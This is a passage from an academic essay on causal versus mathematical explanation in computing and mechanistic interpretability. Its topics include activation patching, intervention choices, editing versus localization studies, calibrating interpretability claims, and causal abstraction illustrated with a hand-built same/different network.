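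In Lange's account, constraints belong to a framework that every possible physical system must fit. Curtis-Trudel adapts this to computers by fixing a set of basic operations and asking what any program built from them could do. We take those operations for granted when we explain a particular run, as when we say that letters appear on a screen because a word processor turns key-presses into patterns of pixels. Turing's theorem also applies to computers that work differently from a Turing machine, because each kind of machine can simulate the other. If an ordinary processor could solve the halting problem, a Turing machine could solve it by simulating the processor.

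These explanations still need a premise about the actual machine, because a theorem about programs applies to a laptop only if the laptop runs such programs. Geiger and colleagues understand running a program as a causal relation between a physical system and a computation. If they are right, an explanation of the laptop's limits starts from a causal fact, even though the step from that fact to the limits is mathematical.

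### What a program computes, and why

People also ask why a program computes one function and not another. The vision scientist David Marr separated this from the questions of which algorithm computes the function and what hardware runs it. One of his examples was a cash register. Customers should pay the same total whether they pay for their shopping all at once or in two piles. If one item costs its marked price, any number of items must then cost the sum of their prices. So a register that meets these requirements has to add.

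Rusanen and Lappi, in *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, argue that explanations of this sort track formal dependence between a task and its requirements, not causal dependence inside the machine. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski worried that Rusanen and Lappi might be mistaking a description of the task for an explanation. They reply that a description becomes explanatory when it also shows how the requirements would differ if the task did. For example, if the shop starts to sell every second item at half price, the rule about piles no longer holds, and the register needs a different function. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, makes a related case for some explanations of how neurons encode information efficiently, comparing them to non-causal explanations in physics and biology.

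Piccinini and Carl Craver disagree. They regard an explanation that leaves out how the system works as a sketch of a mechanism, which shows at most how the system might work. On their view, the account of the cash register is incomplete until it describes, for instance, how the register stores and carries digits. Rusanen and Lappi answer that we need these details to explain how the register calculates its totals, but that they add nothing to the explanation of why the totals have to be sums.

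Rusanen and Lappi seem right about that, but the question "why does this register add?" usually also has a causal answer. An engineer knew what shops need and programmed the register accordingly. If nobody had done so, the rule about piles would still require addition, but this register might do something else. No engineer writes the addition into a neural network that learns to total receipts. Training adjusts the network until its totals are right, so the requirement helps explain what the network does only because a causal process made the network meet it.

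### Scores that can't be fair in every way

A theorem about fairness gives a case from machine learning that doesn't rely on any such process. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that three reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose that a bank's program gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of default, and that the applicants belong to two groups. The bank might want

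- each score to mean what it appears to mean in both groups, so that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 default,
- people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, and
- people who would default to have the same average score in both groups.

Let p be the share of a group that defaults, x the average score of those who repay, and y the average score of those who default. The bank's first requirement makes the average score of the whole group equal to p. We can also calculate that average from x and y, which gives

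p = (1 − p)x + py, or p(1 + x − y) = x.

If 1 + x − y is not 0, then p = x / (1 + x − y), so if both groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same p. The expression 1 + x − y is 0 only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means the program predicts every default perfectly. If the groups default at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no program can meet all three requirements.

Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B default, that scores match default rates within each group, and that people who repay score 0.1 on average in both groups. The formula then gives people who default an average score of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. An engineer looking for the cause of this gap in the bank's neural network might find activations that raise the 0.6 to 0.9 when she changes them. Those activations would make a real difference to the scores. But if the scores still match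 default rates, the average for people in group B who repay has to fall from 0.1 to 0.025, which opens a gap between them and the people in group A who repay.

Studying the network's activations can explain why it has one of these gaps rather than the other, but not why every change she tries leaves a gap somewhere. The theorem explains that, and it applies equally to scores from a loan officer or a program that flips coins. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal-mechanistic, so the theorem's explanation would not qualify, even though it answers a question that people who study the network might well ask.

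### If the constraint had been absent

An interventionist can reply that explanations that cite no causes still answer what-if questions. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers requiring explanations to answer such questions without requiring the answers to describe interventions. Reutlinger (2015), in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Non-Causal Explanations?*, proposes that causal and non-causal explanations both work by showing what the outcome depends on, and applies this account to the Königsberg bridges.

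The examples fit this proposal well. If the two groups had defaulted at the same rate, the bank could have met all three requirements. If there had been five items to sort, 7 comparisons would have been enough. If a computer had a known, fixed amount of memory, a larger one could decide whether its programs stop. None of these suppositions requires an impossible world, as "if 13 had not been prime" does.

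*Explanatory abstractions* argues that explanations that cite no causes work by giving information about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Suppose a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. If we know only that 23 strawberries necessarily can't be divided equally among three, it is doubtful that we can explain her failure. If we also learn that 24 would have worked, we have a thin explanation, and the general rule about multiples of three gives a much better one. The necessity is the same in all three cases, so it can't account for the improvement. Similarly, the formula for n items explains more about sorting than the fact that 15 comparisons are too few for eight items.

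This argument is less convincing for the halting problem, because much of what we learn from Turing's proof is that the code of H makes no difference. Woodward suggests that we might also drop the what-if requirement for some explanations that show what is irrelevant. But without interventions or what-if questions, little of his original account of causal explanation remains.

Some of the what-if questions are about changes that people could actually make, such as building an eighth bridge in Königsberg, which would have made the walk possible. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, still denies that the arrangement of the bridges *causes* the walk to be impossible. He requires the process by which we change X to be distinct from the relation between X and Y. The builders cause the arrangement, but once they have finished the eighth bridge, nothing more needs to happen for the walk to become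 possible. Woodward notes that Pearl doesn't seem to impose this condition. Icard's definition doesn't either, which is why his program about students and pencils has arrows that represent definitions. Under their rules, a model could include an arrow from the difference in default rates to the conflict between the bank's requirements. Whether the explanation counts as causal therefore depends partly on the rule for intervening. Even if the model includes that arrow, it starts from a fact about the applicants and not from anything inside the program.

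Woodward also suggests what gives such explanations their direction, a question Buijsman left open for explanations by constraint. The builders' intentions explain the arrangement of the bridges. If the impossibility of the walk also explained the arrangement, the arrangement would have two separate explanations that always occurred together for no reason. It is more plausible that the intentions explain the arrangement and the arrangement explains the impossibility. Lange objects that interventionism does not rule out the two separate explanations. Woodward agrees that he is making a further assumption, which extends a principle of causal reasoning to non-causal explanation.

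The philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski argues that if explanation consists in tracking objective dependence, there are no mathematical explanations. He thinks the apparent examples are either very abstract descriptions of mechanisms or new descriptions of what we wanted to explain. The sorting argument might be an abstract description of a mechanism, since it relies on the fact that one component, a comparison, has two possible results. The fairness theorem is harder to see this way because it assumes nothing about how the scores are produced. One could call it a new description of the bank's requirements, but the explanation still would not cite a cause.

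### Two questions about one failure

The same event can have both a causal and a mathematical explanation. Suppose an engineer writes a program to sort eight items with 15 comparisons, and it puts one list in the wrong order. She discovers that the program never compared the third item with the fifth. If she replaces another comparison with that one, the program may sort the list correctly, so she has found a cause. But 15 comparisons have only 32,768 possible sequences of results, and each sequence can lead to the right answer for only one of the 40,320 possible orders of eight items. The program therefore still fails on at least 7,552 orders.

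Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that a small change in what we want to explain often moves us between causal and mathematical explanation. For example, "Why did the program fail on this list?" has a causal answer, while "Why does it fail on some list?" has a mathematical one. She thinks a single, precise question can sometimes have both kinds of answer.

The same model can also serve both purposes. Andersen's main example is a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey, in which the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators and b is a constant. A poison that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. If ecologists use these equations to model the moose and wolves on one island, this is a prediction that could be false. But the ratio must fall in any system that obeys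 the equations. Similarly, someone who has watched a program sort lists might predict that it needs at least 16 comparisons for some lists of eight numbers. The prediction would fail if the program doesn't rely on comparisons. For instance, if the lists always contain the numbers 1 to 8, it can put each number n in position n.

Andersen distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "causal explanation". In the narrow sense, the connection between what explains and what is explained must itself be causal. In the broad sense, a cause need only appear somewhere in the explanation. She prefers the narrow sense because, at the extreme, the broad one makes "causal explanation" mean nothing more than "explanation". The term loses meaning in a similar way if we infer from the causal role of each comparison that any explanation of how many comparisons a program needs must be causal.

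The counting argument correctly explains why the 15-comparison program fails, and it is not causal in the narrow sense, so the triviality claim is false in that sense. A defender of the claim can point out that the program's code already determines its failures. Anyone could run it on all 40,320 orders and count the failures, and a record of how each run reached its result would be a causal account. But the engineer could not learn from that record whether a better program would avoid the failures, and she can learn this from the counting argument, which doesn't refer to her code. Her program still has a full causal structure, and she can intervene on every step of it, but the best explanation of why it can't sort every list doesn't mention how any step affects another.

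## What an intervention inside a neural network shows

The limits on sorting hold for every program that sorts by comparing items, but most questions about neural networks concern one network and one kind of output. Someone who asks why a language model answers "Paris" or refuses a request wants to know which activations produced that output. Researchers try to find out by changing activations and letting the rest of the network run.

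### Activations as variables

Asiaee treats a network as a causal model in which the activations are the variables and the layers' functions are the mechanisms. Setting an activation to 0 may change activations in later layers, but not in earlier ones.

Researchers rarely treat a whole layer as one variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives, which include single neurons (each is one number in a layer's list), attention heads, and directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons. Replacing a whole layer affects everything that passes through it, but we learn little about how the layer works. A single neuron is more specific, but it often responds to several unrelated things.

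In a transformer, the heads in a layer all add their results to the same running total, the residual stream. If we leave out some other parts of the layer, the computation is

r′ = r + W₁o₁ + W₂o₂ + …

where r is the total before the layer, r′ is the total after it, each o is one head's output and each W is a fixed matrix. Every later layer reads from this total, so many different heads can influence the same later step.

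Mueller and colleagues measure the influence of a component z by its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z₁ is the value z ordinarily takes on x, z₂ is the replacement value, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Paris". The effect depends on x, m and z₂ as well as z, so two studies of the same component can correctly report different effects.

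### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe would be just as accurate if a researcher deleted every layer after the one it reads. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with the right instruments might be able to do this, but it wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

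The problem is worse for language models, because their activations determine the whole text, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. In principle, a powerful enough probe could therefore detect whether the text contains an even number of commas, although the network may never use this. Researchers try to avoid such results by keeping probes simple and comparing them with baselines. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many probing methods without proper experimental design seemed to extract more information from random lists of numbers than from a trained network's activations.

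Some methods start with a probe and then intervene. Millière and Buckner describe one that Ravfogel and colleagues developed, called iterative nullspace projection. To find out whether a model uses the difference between singular and plural nouns, a researcher

1. trains a simple probe to distinguish singular from plural nouns by their activations,
2. removes from the activations the direction that the probe relies on,
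3. trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats the removal until no simple probe succeeds, and
4. runs the rest of the network on the altered activations.

If the model now gets more verb endings wrong, it was using some of what the researcher removed. Repeating the probing and removal matters because a network may hold the same information in several directions, and the first probe finds only one. But removing a direction means replacing the values along it with a constant, and the result depends on which constant the researcher uses.

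### Choosing the replacement value

Consider a network that reads an input x, which is 0 or 1, and computes

- a := x + 3
- y := a − 3

The activation a is always 3 or 4, and the output y is always 0 or 1. We can intervene on a in three common ways when the input is 1. To zero it, we run the first line, replace the 4 with 0 and run the second line. To set it to its mean, we first run the network on many inputs and average the values of a. If the two inputs are equally common, the mean is 3.5, and we use that instead of the 4. For an interchange intervention, we run the network on input 0, store the value 3, then run it on input 1 and replace the 4 with the 3.

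| Intervention on input 1 | Value of a | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Zeroing | 0 | −3 |
| Averaging | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Interchange with input 0 | 3 | 0 |

No input makes this network output −3 or 0.5. Zeroing a reduces y by 4, although differences in a change y by at most 1 in ordinary use. Zeroing a could also switch on parts of a larger network that are normally idle. For example, a later unit that computes the larger of 0 and 2 − a would output 0 on every input, but zeroing a would make it output 2. The researcher would then be measuring an effect through a path that no input activates.

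*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some projects replace activations with zeros, some with means, and others use interchange interventions. Supporters of interchange argue that zeros and means take the model too far from activations that can occur. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, offers zeroing for when the researcher has no contrasting pair of answers to swap between. Zero is a reasonable choice for units that are usually 0 anyway. Mueller (2024) makes this exception in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* for sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features with only a few switched on at once.

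Interchange interventions can miss effects that zeroing finds. Suppose the last line is y := a − c, where c is another activation that equals 3 on every input. Replacing c with its value on another input changes nothing, because that value is also 3. Setting c to 0 on input 1 changes y from 1 to 4. So c doesn't help explain why the network outputs 1 on one input and 0 on another, but deleting it to save memory will break the network. Whether c is a difference-maker depends on which changes we consider, as it did for the programs that Koppel and Jackson discuss.

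An interchange intervention can also produce a state that no input produces. Mueller borrows an example in which two neurons together always give a point on a circle. Suppose the points are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their mean is the centre, (0, 0). If we run an input that gives (1, 0) and replace only the first number with its value from an input that gives (0, 1), we also get (0, 0). Each neuron is 0 on some inputs, but the two are never 0 together. Replacing both values at once avoids this, provided that we know the neurons belong together.

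### Swapping activations between two prompts

To intervene in a language model, researchers usually choose two prompts that differ in one respect. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores all the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". Finally, the researcher runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces the output of one component with its stored value from the France prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information about the country, and the rest of the network uses it.

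The change is often partial, so researchers report a fraction. Let g be a score for how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin". Asiaee defines recovery as

(g after replacement − g on the Germany prompt) / (g on the France prompt − g on the Germany prompt)

If the three scores are 2, −4 and 4, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Asiaee sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. This keeps extreme cases from dominating the average, but a component that makes the model prefer "Berlin" even more strongly gets the same 0 as one that does nothing.

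The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. If both prompts ask about capital cities, a component that recognises such questions may have almost the same activations on each. Swapping those activations would then have almost no effect, even though the model might not answer at all without the component. Zeller's debugging method, which compared a failing run with a working one, had the same limit.

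### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose the last line of a network is y := a OR b, so y is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1. On some input both are 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves y at 1 because the other is still 1. A researcher who changes one activation at a time would conclude that neither affects the output.

Mueller considers this a systematic weakness of counterfactual methods, which judge a component by whether the output would change without it. In his example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, but it seems absurd to conclude that neither rock broke it. He thinks the problem may be common in neural networks, since engineers can often delete large parts of a network without much loss of performance.

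A study can also miss a component whose removal has a small effect. Suppose y is a + b but can't exceed 1, and a and b are both 0.9. Then y is 1, and removing either activation lowers it only to 0.9, while removing both lowers it to 0. A study that keeps only components with an effect above 0.2 when removed individually would drop both a and b.

Replacing activations in the opposite direction can reveal such causes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda compare the OR case with an AND case, in which y is 1 only if a and b are both 1. They use a clean run, where a and b are both 1, and a corrupted run, where both are 0. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run, and denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run.

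| Run | y with a OR b | y with a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with a noised to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted (a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with a denoised to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising one activation has an effect only in the AND case, and denoising one has an effect only in the OR case. Mueller recommends doing both, but this still isn't enough for y := (a OR b) AND (c OR d). If all four are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising any one of them leaves y at 1, and denoising any one leaves y at 0. We would have to change two at once, and a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads to try.

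Mueller acknowledges that when he wrote, nobody had found components in a large language model that were each fully sufficient at the same time. Usually each component adds a measurable amount. Researchers had found backup heads, which do little until another head is removed and then take over some of its work, like the second payment service in the kind of case Koppel and Jackson describe. Mueller expects a search to find the main head and miss the backup. But if the backup replaced the main head perfectly, removing either one alone would change nothing, and the search would miss both.

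### Holding other variables at values they did not have

In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way to recognise redundant causes. For example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match would be enough to burn it down. To test the first match, Halpern and Pearl suppose, contrary to fact, that the second was never lit. The forest then burns if the first match is lit and survives if it isn't. They also check that, with the first match lit, supposing the second unlit doesn't by itself prevent the fire. The first match meets both conditions, so it is a cause, and by the same test so is the second.

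For y := a OR b, if we hold b at 0 and change a from 1 to 0, the output changes from 1 to 0, so a counts as a cause. By the same test with a held at 0, b also counts as a cause.

The method needs some restriction, or it finds too many causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) considers a backup assassin who would have killed the victim if the first assassin had not poisoned the drink. If we suppose that the first assassin did not poison it, the death depends on the backup, who in fact did nothing. Halpern and Pearl's definition rules out such causes by also requiring the effect to still occur when we hold intermediate events as they actually were. If we suppose that the first assassin did not poison the drink and hold fixed that the backup did not either, the victim lives, so the backup's presence is not a cause. An idle backup head would fail the test for the same reason.

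Halpern later changed the rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) so that other variables may be held only at their actual values. Neither match is then a cause by itself, but each is part of the cause, which is the pair. The definitions differ only in what they call a cause, so anyone who knows that y is a OR b can predict the result of every run under either definition.

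The older rule has a practical drawback in a network. If a and b are both copies of the input, no input makes a equal to 1 and b equal to 0, but the test requires that state. The researcher can recognise the redundancy only by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself, which interchange interventions were meant to avoid.

### When a cause of a cause has no effect

Mueller's other objection is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker would not have survived without ducking and would not have ducked without the boulder, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. As a program, with boulder set to 1, this is

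- duck := boulder
- alive := 1 if duck = 1 or boulder = 0, otherwise 0

Setting boulder to 0 changes duck to 0, and setting duck to 0 changes alive to 0, but setting boulder to 0 leaves alive at 1. In Woodward's terms, the boulder is a contributing cause but not a total cause, like the birth control pill whose two effects on thrombosis cancel out.

Many studies of networks look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce some behaviour, and keep only the components that affect the final output. This can leave gaps, because a component may affect a later part of the circuit without affecting the output. One study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, looked for the features that make it predict "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led to this feature. Mueller repeated the search but measured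 each component's effect on the layer 3 feature instead of on the prediction. He found a chain that ran from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers, then to features for increasing sequences, and finally to the layer 3 feature.

His search also found features for citations that contain numbers, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. Searching for every local influence would add too many components for anyone to understand the result. Mueller recommends keeping some of them and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about the two components it connects, without assuming that the earlier one also affects the output.

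### Editing a place and finding what is stored there

Changing a component can change some behaviour even if the network does not store or compute the behaviour there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the inference from one to the other for facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model in their illustration gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability comes back. Layers that restore more of it are supposed to carry more information about the fact.

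Hase and colleagues compared tracing with an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, editing should work best in the same layer. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, each at nine different layers. In layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to 0. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

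Part of the reason is that the edits worked almost everywhere. In every layer but the last, the average edit achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible increase in the probability of the false answer, so there was little variation left to explain. But tracing accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the choice of layer left unexplained. Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them, and perform two other tasks. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained, even on a task they had designed to resemble tracing.

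They conclude that tracing shows where the activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. They tested only two models on short English statements and warned that larger models might behave differently.

Earlier researchers trained a probe on each attention head of a model to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added to each head's output a vector pointing from the average untruthful answer to the average truthful one, which made the model's answers more truthful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They also tried editing 16 random groups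 of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen by the probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

This is weaker evidence that those heads are special than it looks, because the vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head on which the probe did badly would also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each group of heads, training the edit to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones while changing nothing else. At the heads chosen by the probes, the best edit worked about as well as training all the heads, but at random groups it often worked just as well.

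They then tried single heads, and 5 of 24 random heads were as effective as training all of them. None of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work as well, though 24 is too few for a precise estimate. The heads chosen by the probes kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own.

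An edit to a variable can control a program's output even if the variable has never carried any information. Suppose y := a + b, where a carries the answer and b is 0 on every input. Adding 1 to b changes y exactly as adding 1 to a does. Attention heads all add their outputs to the residual stream, so a trained edit can introduce a signal at many of them. An interchange intervention distinguishes a from b, because b is always 0 and swapping in its value from another input changes nothing.

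By the interventionist standard, each of those 5 heads causes truthful answers, and probably so do 200 others. The claim is therefore true but not very informative. It becomes informative if we allow only values that the head produces on some input, so how informative a causal claim about a network is depends largely on which changes we allow.

Wang and Veitch point out that "localized" has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest, it means only that an edit at a certain place can change the behaviour, which the edit has already shown. In the strongest, the place is the only one where an edit can do this, or at least a necessary one. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires something close to the strongest sense, because a change in other heads could make the model's output untruthful.

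### What researchers should state

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which kinds of evidence support which claims, following Pearl's distinction between observing, intervening and asking what would have happened in a particular case. Its example is refusal.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
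| A probe predicts refusals from a layer | Refusal is decodable from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
| On one prompt that tricked the model, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on this prompt | The change will work on other prompts |

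They say that claims about particular cases remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong when the claim is about a specified change to activations, because a researcher can keep the random draws fixed, run the same prompt again with the change, and see what happens. The difficulty is real when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because the researcher has to know which activations represent honesty and what to hold fixed.

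Joshi and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If restoring a group of heads restores a behaviour, the group is sufficient in those conditions, but other groups may be sufficient too. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity, and they say that calling a circuit "the" mechanism requires further evidence.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. Language models did most of the rating, with some human checking. In 99 of the 185 claims they could score, or 53.5%, the wording could suggest more than the method had shown. Typically, a paper had replaced activations and then described the result as "the circuit", or had trained a probe and written that the model "encodes" something. The percentage is rough. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases don't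 count, and it was 41.9% when the main rating model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure reflects the field's vocabulary and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

Their own vocabulary is inconsistent too. In their instructions for the raters, "encodes" is the strongest kind of causal claim, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. Researchers using the checklist are supposed to name the quantity they measured, the kind of evidence their method provides, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, and the models and tasks the claim covers.

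Asiaee adds that researchers must say how they chose the inputs and interventions and how they scored the results. They can test only some inputs and replacements, so the measured effect is an estimate, and it has no definite meaning without these details.

In one of Asiaee's experiments, the result depended heavily on the choice of interventions. He compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with smaller versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of the retained units in both networks with their values on another image, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the best of the smaller versions agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. A claim that a smaller version matches the original is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which interventions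 were used.

He also deals with researchers who check their results as they go. For n tests with scores between 0 and 1, a standard 95% margin of error is

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

which is about 0.03 for 2,000 tests. This holds only if the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who looks after every hundred tests and stops when the result is good has many chances to be misled by luck. A simple margin that remains valid however often the researcher looks is about 0.07 for 2,000 tests. Asiaee's preferred method takes account of how much the scores actually vary, and in one experiment it reduced the margin to about 0.005.

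That experiment used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Restoring 13 heads recovered 97% of the model's preference for the right name, and restoring only 3 recovered 96%. Asiaee's method can certify that both figures are above 95%. It can't determine whether 3 heads or 13 better explain how the model picks the name, and Asiaee says that certification doesn't show whether an explanation captures the causal structure. If every test input made a and b both equal to 1 in y := a OR b, a researcher who changed one of them at a time could certify that neither has any effect.

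## Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

If a researcher could intervene on every activation of a network, alone and in every combination, the results would show how each activation affects the others. But they would help little with the questions people usually ask about a network, such as those in the Stanford AI Lab post: whether it can handle a certain kind of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to use.

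Geiger, Harding and Icard compare studying a neural network to having unlimited access to a brain. If we could record and change every neuron while a child solved a puzzle, we would probably still be far from explaining how the child solved it. We are already in this position with neural networks. Beckers and Halpern (2018) write in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the problem is often that the only causal model we have is too complicated for people to understand.

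Physicists deal with the same problem in gases. A litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, and a list of their movements would be useless for predicting what happens when we heat it, but temperature and pressure are enough. A short list of variables can also be badly chosen, however. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, point out that studies therefore reached opposite conclusions about the effect of total cholesterol.

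Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simpler causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. For example, a model of a gas's temperature and pressure abstracts a model of its molecules if it correctly predicts the effect of heating the gas. A model that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol does not abstract one that separates LDL from HDL, because the effect of raising the total depends on which of the two rises.

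### When two causal models agree

Let L be the detailed (low-level) model and H the simple (high-level) one. To compare them, we need two translations. The function τ takes a complete state of L, with a value for every variable, and gives a state of H. The function ω takes an intervention on L and gives an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

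τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is L after the intervention i, H_ω(i) is H after the translated intervention, and "Run" means computing the value of every variable. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model and run it. H is an exact transformation of L if the two sides are always equal. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two models must also match on ordinary runs.

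Under the translations, each state of H and each intervention on H must correspond to at least one in L, but parts of L may have no counterpart in H. The function ω must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their translations.

Suppose intervention i sets LDL one unit higher and intervention j sets HDL one unit higher. Both translate to setting total cholesterol one unit higher, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for i and j. The left-hand side differs because i makes heart disease worse and j makes it better. Therefore, no model of total cholesterol and heart disease can satisfy the equation for both interventions.

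Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations for models with random influences, where both sides of the equation are probability distributions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapted the definition to deterministic models such as neural networks.

A constructive abstraction is a special case in which τ comes from sorting the low-level variables into groups. Each high-level variable X has its own group, Π_X, and a function π_X that computes the value of X from the values in the group. The groups can't overlap, and the simple model H ignores any variables left over. These functions together determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if this τ and ω make it an exact transformation of L. An intervention on L translates to an intervention on H only if it sets whole groups, since setting only part of a group leaves the value of X unclear.

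### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate these definitions with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because the objects in each pair match. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because the objects in each pair differ. It is no for a pair of diamonds and a smiling face with a frowning one, because only the diamonds match. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with some help from symbols, but pigeons and most other primates have not managed it, so psychologists use the task to test abstract thought.

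The obvious algorithm is the earlier circuit with B₁ and B₂. In this circuit, B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. Each is 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hand-built a small neural network that runs this circuit. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. ReLU(n), which most neural networks use in some form, is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise.

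- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
- k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)
- k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above 0, so their sum is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. Let p be that difference and q the difference between x₃ and x₄. Then k₁ + k₂ is |p − q| and k₃ + k₄ is p + q, which gives

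y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The last two weights have to be negative, as in the formula Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network. If both were +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, but it should be 0, which stands for "yes".

To match the network to the circuit, we pair each Aᵢ with xᵢ. We pair B₁ with the group {h₁, h₂}, and B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise. B₂ works the same way with {h₃, h₄}. We pair C with y, and C is 1 if y is 0 or less. The four units of the second hidden layer have no counterpart in the circuit.

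| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
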